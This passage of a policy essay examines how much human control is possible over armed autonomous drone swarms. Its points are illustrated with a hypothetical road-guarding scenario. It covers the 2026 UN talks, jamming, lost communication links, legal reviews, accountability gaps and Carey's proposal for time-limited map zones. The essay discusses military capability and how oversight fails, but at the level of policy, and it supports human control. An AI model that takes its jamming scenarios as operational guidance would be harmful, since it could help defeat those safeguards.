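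The convention's review conference in November did not produce a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, although 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to a campaign count reported in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the final night from the perspective of a treaty supporter. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions.

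The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Until states agree on more, the officer has to rely on existing law and national policy, neither of which specifies how many minutes a swarm may operate alone.

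### Whether anyone can keep control of a swarm

Diplomats had noticed the problem by 2016, when the chair's summary of an expert meeting said that if swarms of autonomous weapons multiplied a force's strength, "it would be unclear how meaningful human control could be maintained". Ekelhof and Persi Paoli replied in 2020 that interaction between machines may remove human control in some circumstances, but that swarming does not make this inevitable. In their view, people can remain effectively involved if their involvement shifts towards the swarm as a whole.

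Their reply is reasonable, but it sets a low standard, because a loss of control could be common without being inevitable. Verbruggen's review, published a few months before their study, describes four obstacles in more detail.

*Mental load* is a problem even for a bored operator with little to do, because they need time to work out the swarm's state when something goes wrong. Operators also tend to judge a swarm by how it looks, but a neat formation may be performing badly.

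*Interface and control design* determines what the operator can influence. Verbruggen argues that nobody can command a swarm "as such", because physically there are only individual robots. Changing a setting or moving a leader affects the robots, and the group's behaviour follows. This is a useful correction to talk of commanding the whole swarm. One could say the same of a battalion, but soldiers know they belong to one and can ask what its commander wants.

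*Lost communications* include delays and partial failures as well as jamming. Live reports from every robot need a lot of bandwidth, but reports that pass through leaders arrive late. Verbruggen concludes that swarms may not suit tasks that require a person to make time-critical decisions, and such tasks make up much of warfare.

Swarms with emergent behaviour are the least predictable, because checking each robot does not show how the group will behave. Some researchers doubt that people could reliably abort a mission once such a swarm began to act dangerously.

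These obstacles make one another worse. An operator who can barely predict what the swarm would do alone needs the link more, and a long delay makes an unpredictable swarm even harder to follow. A more predictable swarm with a smaller task could avoid much of this, so how much control people keep depends largely on decisions they make before launch.

### Before launch

The earliest legal check comes during development. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty the United States has not ratified, obliges states to review whether a new weapon would break the law. Verbruggen reports that many states lack adequate arrangements for these reviews. In 2019 it was also unclear who had to review projects shared by several European countries.

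A review of the road-guarding swarm should include a test in which testers cut the communications link. The swarm has good communications for only the first ten minutes of this hour-long mission, so testing only under those conditions would tell engineers very little about how it behaves for the remaining fifty.

The officer then sets the limits for the day. In 2021, the Red Cross recommended limiting the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which a force uses an autonomous weapon. Limiting targets to armoured vehicles is safer than allowing the drones to attack "anything that enters", provided they can recognise such vehicles reliably. An area limit is easier to apply, because a drone needs only its position to check it. A time limit is easier still, but an officer who allows an hour is assuming that the road will stay as it was when they last looked.

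The officer and the designers also have to decide beforehand what the drones should do if the link is lost. The drones could fly home, keep watching without attacking, or carry on as ordered. Alternatively, their permission to attack could expire every fifteen minutes unless the officer renews it. In the example, permission given at two o'clock would expire at a quarter past, so the drones would be armed and unsupervised for five minutes instead of fifty. But the road would have no armed guard for the last forty-five minutes, and an enemy who knew this could open the road by jamming the link.

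Limits on a whole group are harder to enforce than limits on one machine. Suppose the officer allows the swarm three attacks in total, and the drones keep count by radio. If the jamming splits them into two groups that cannot reach each other, each group may still have three attacks left by its own count, and together they could make six. Letting only three named drones attack, once each, keeps the total at three however the swarm divides, but it is less flexible because those three may be at the wrong end of the road.

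### During the mission

For the first ten minutes, the officer can observe the drones, redirect them and stop them. These abilities can fail separately. A weak link might carry a short order to stop but no video, so the officer could stop the swarm but not see whether that was necessary.

Now suppose that at half past two, another unit reports that buses full of fleeing families have turned on to the road behind an enemy armoured vehicle. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The excessive harm is now apparent to the officer, who cannot relay this to the drones. The drones' sensors can pick up the buses, but unless the designers included a way to recognise buses and a rule for weighing the danger to them, the drones will treat the vehicle as a valid target.

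Artillery shells cannot be recalled either, and they are lawful, so a defender of the swarm might compare the two. The comparison is more convincing for a swarm that flies straight to one target and explodes than for one that waits for something to appear. A shell usually lands within a minute or two, whereas the swarm has half an hour left. Verbruggen argues that diplomats should not judge swarms by the standards for munitions, because a swarm can do far more after launch and its robots keep responding to one another. She concludes that some control after launch is necessary.

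The officer cannot reach the drones directly, so the options are to warn the bus drivers, ask other units to stop the traffic, or send up an aircraft to relay an order. Somebody should have planned for this before the mission, because there may not be time to find a relay aircraft once it has started.

Even a relayed order might reach only part of the swarm. Suppose only fourteen of twenty drones receive the order to stop and fly home. A swarm designed to cover for lost drones may treat the fourteen as lost and spread the other six along the road. Designers can avoid this by making each drone pass on an order to stop, and by making the others treat a drone that was ordered home differently from one that crashed. They also have to protect the order against forgery, or an enemy could send the swarm home.

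### Afterwards

Suppose the drones attack the armoured vehicle and the explosion kills people in the first bus. Investigators have to establish what happened before they can decide who should be held responsible. Verbruggen suggests that an autonomous system could log every decision it makes for people to assess later. In a swarm, there may be no single log that contains the whole decision, because one drone may have seen the vehicle, several may have bid for the attack, and the drone that won may have destroyed its log when it hit the target. It would help if each drone also stored copies of its neighbours' messages.

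Errors in emergent swarms are also hard to recreate, as Verbruggen notes, because small differences in timing and position can change what the group does. Investigators may learn what each drone did but not whether the same swarm would behave the same way again.

Several people could bear some responsibility:

- the officer, if the families' escape was foreseeable and an hour was too long
- the officer's superiors, if they knew that the enemy was jamming the area and ordered the mission anyway
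- the testers or reviewers, if they approved the swarm without trying it with the link cut
- the engineers, if the drones mistook a civilian vehicle for an armoured one.

But a mistake is not necessarily a war crime, because war crimes usually require intent or knowledge, though some courts accept recklessness. If everyone took reasonable care, there may be nobody to convict. The state can still owe compensation for an unlawful attack, and it can discipline people for carelessness that falls short of a crime.

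The doctrine of command responsibility does not easily fill this gap. It makes commanders liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes that they knew, or had reason to know, their subordinates were committing. Software cannot commit a crime, so there is no guilty subordinate. The case against a commander has to concern the commander's own decision to use this weapon in this way.

Besides the danger of unfairly blaming an operator, Verbruggen sees a danger that people who use many networked machines at once will feel less responsible for the result. A good record of who decided what can make unfair blame less likely, but it probably does less to make people feel responsible.

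Drones that crashed without exploding may also kill someone who walks along the road after the mission. If the link is still down at three o'clock, the officer may not know how many of these drones there are or where they fell.

### Mapped limits or live approval

Carey makes the most developed case for having humans make their decisions before launch. He argues that approving each attack requires a working link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. A Ukrainian commander describes a zone about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front where drones make movement nearly suicidal. Jamming is routine there, and human involvement in an attack often ends hundreds of metres from the target.

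Under Carey's replacement, a commander selects a "program" for the weapon, which covers the types of target, the rules for attacking them and the level of autonomy. The commander also divides the battlefield into cells and gives each a risk rating and a limit on autonomy that lasts for a fixed time. Each weapon has a certified rating for how well it can carry out each program. A suitably rated weapon may attack by itself in an empty cell. Near a hospital, only a more highly rated weapon may do so, and any other needs direct human control. The weapon carries the map and a clock, so it can change its behaviour at a boundary without receiving a message. When the time runs out or the weapon crosses a boundary, it falls back to its most restrictive mode until it gets a new designation.

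Limits on area and time suit swarms in some ways. Each drone can check its own position and the time, however unpredictably the group behaves, just as it can verify that it will not collide with another drone. Armed forces already use areas in which weapons are free to fire for a set period. The records would also help investigators, because they would show who set each boundary, when they set it and when it expired.

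However, the proposal may not change what happens on the road. Carey's triggers are an expired window and a crossed boundary, not a lost link. If the officer rated the road as empty at two o'clock and authorised attacks until three, the drones' map still shows it as empty when the buses arrive. Carey acknowledges that keeping the designations right as the battle moves is "the real work". But jamming prevents commanders from sending corrections, so the windows have to be short enough for the original rating to stay true.

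Certification is also difficult, because a rating for one drone is little evidence of how twenty will perform, and a rating for twenty may no longer be valid after six have crashed. Any boundary would have to apply to the target's position as well as the drone's, because drones could attack across it without crossing it themselves. A drone over an empty field, for example, might fire at something that its neighbour had spotted beside a hospital.

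Commanders could also end up approving maps as hastily as targets. Carey would welcome AI-drafted maps as long as people make the decisions. But a 10-by-10-kilometre area divided into cells 500 metres across has 400 cells, and an officer who reviewed them all in an hour would have nine seconds for each. Larger cells would allow more time for each but would be more likely to include both a farmhouse and an empty field.

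Live approval has the advantage of using the latest information. Verbruggen notes that the operators of ordinary drones and aircraft check whether the situation has changed before they attack. On the road, someone with a working video link would see the buses, which nobody expected when the mission began. The rule is also simple to apply when the link fails, because drones that need approval can watch the road but not attack. Carey himself accepts that approval still works in calmer conditions, or with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed.

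He goes too far in saying that a safeguard which survives only in ideal conditions "is worse than none at all". Approval that works for only ten minutes is still useful during that time, but it becomes dangerous if people design the rest of the mission as though it will always be available.

Carey's warning about speed is more persuasive. He argues that an operator who approves a machine's targets within seconds is only giving formal approval, without exercising judgment. A right of veto can be weaker still, because the attack goes ahead if the person does nothing. If the software allows ten seconds to object and the officer needs thirty to understand the situation, in practice nobody has decided to attack. Annett and Giordano raised the same objection to approval that comes after software has ranked the targets. It is a reason to measure how long people need to decide before relying on their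 consent.

Limits and approval work best together. Limits cap the harm the drones can do without a link, and live approval allows more within those limits while the link lasts. For the road, that could mean letting the drones attack on their own only while the officer has good reason to think the road is empty, and requiring approval after that. The officer would have less protection against jamming, which may be acceptable for a road but not for a ship under missile attack.

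### Swarms that should not carry weapons

For some swarms, limits and supervision may not be enough, even in combination. The Red Cross recommended in 2021 that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also wants to rule out using any autonomous weapon against people. Article 36, a British campaign group named after the rule on weapons reviews, also wants to prohibit systems that target people and systems that nobody can meaningfully control. Both proposals apply to autonomous weapons in general and would not ban swarms as such.

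The prohibition on unpredictable weapons could rule out armed swarms whose group behaviour nobody can foresee, even if every drone works perfectly. This would depend on how much prediction counts as "sufficient". For example, an officer needs to know what the swarm could attack and when it will stop, but not which drone will attack. The ban on targeting people would be easier to apply. It would allow a swarm to attack uncrewed boats but not foot soldiers, although vehicles with people inside are harder to classify.

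One argument against such bans is that an enemy may not observe them. Another is that a swarm might sometimes harm fewer civilians than the alternative, such as shelling the whole road. The second argument is a good reason to compare a swarm with the weapons it would replace, but a commander can make that comparison only if the swarm's behavior is predictable enough.

Unarmed swarms avoid the worst danger but still need oversight. Verbruggen warns that an unarmed swarm might stray into another country's airspace, where defenders could not tell that it was unarmed and might treat it as an attack. The swarm's reports can also lead others to attack the wrong target. A military can add weapons later, so a legal review of a surveillance swarm may need to be repeated.

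### Whether "command, not control" lowers the standard

The best argument for the phrase is that it is accurate, because after ten past two the officer does not control the drones in any ordinary sense. Saying otherwise could lead people to trust a safeguard that has stopped working, and to blame the officer for failing to do something impossible. "Command" directs attention to the decisions the officer did make: the road, the type of target, the hour, and what the drones should do without a link. Carey thinks responsibility should attach to decisions like these, which people make at human speed. NATO doctrine also ties command to personal accountability, so using the word does not excuse anyone from responsibility.

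The phrase can even fit the campaigners' standard. Verbruggen takes her definition of human control from Richard Moyes of Article 36, who described it as a mechanism for achieving a commander's intent. On that view, command sets the intent, and control is whatever makes the result match it.

But the argument against the phrase "command, not control" also starts here. If control is what makes the result match the intent, an officer who has only command can't be sure that the swarm will do what the officer intended. Every swarm that takes off on somebody's order has a commander, so a rule that required only command would exclude hardly anything. The officer's duty to call off an attack when the facts change continues after the order, and "command, not control" is more likely to leave out this duty than any other part of the job.

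The word "command" also makes the swarm sound like a subordinate. A commander whose soldiers commit a crime can sometimes argue in defense that there was no reason to expect it. An officer who uses an unpredictable weapon should not have that defense, because its unpredictability was a reason not to use it.

The phrase therefore clarifies who gave the order, but it lowers the standard of oversight if it replaces the duty to monitor the swarm and stop it when necessary. An armed force that uses the phrase could guard against this by stating, for each mission, who is watching the swarm, who can stop it, and how long it may attack when nobody can stop it.
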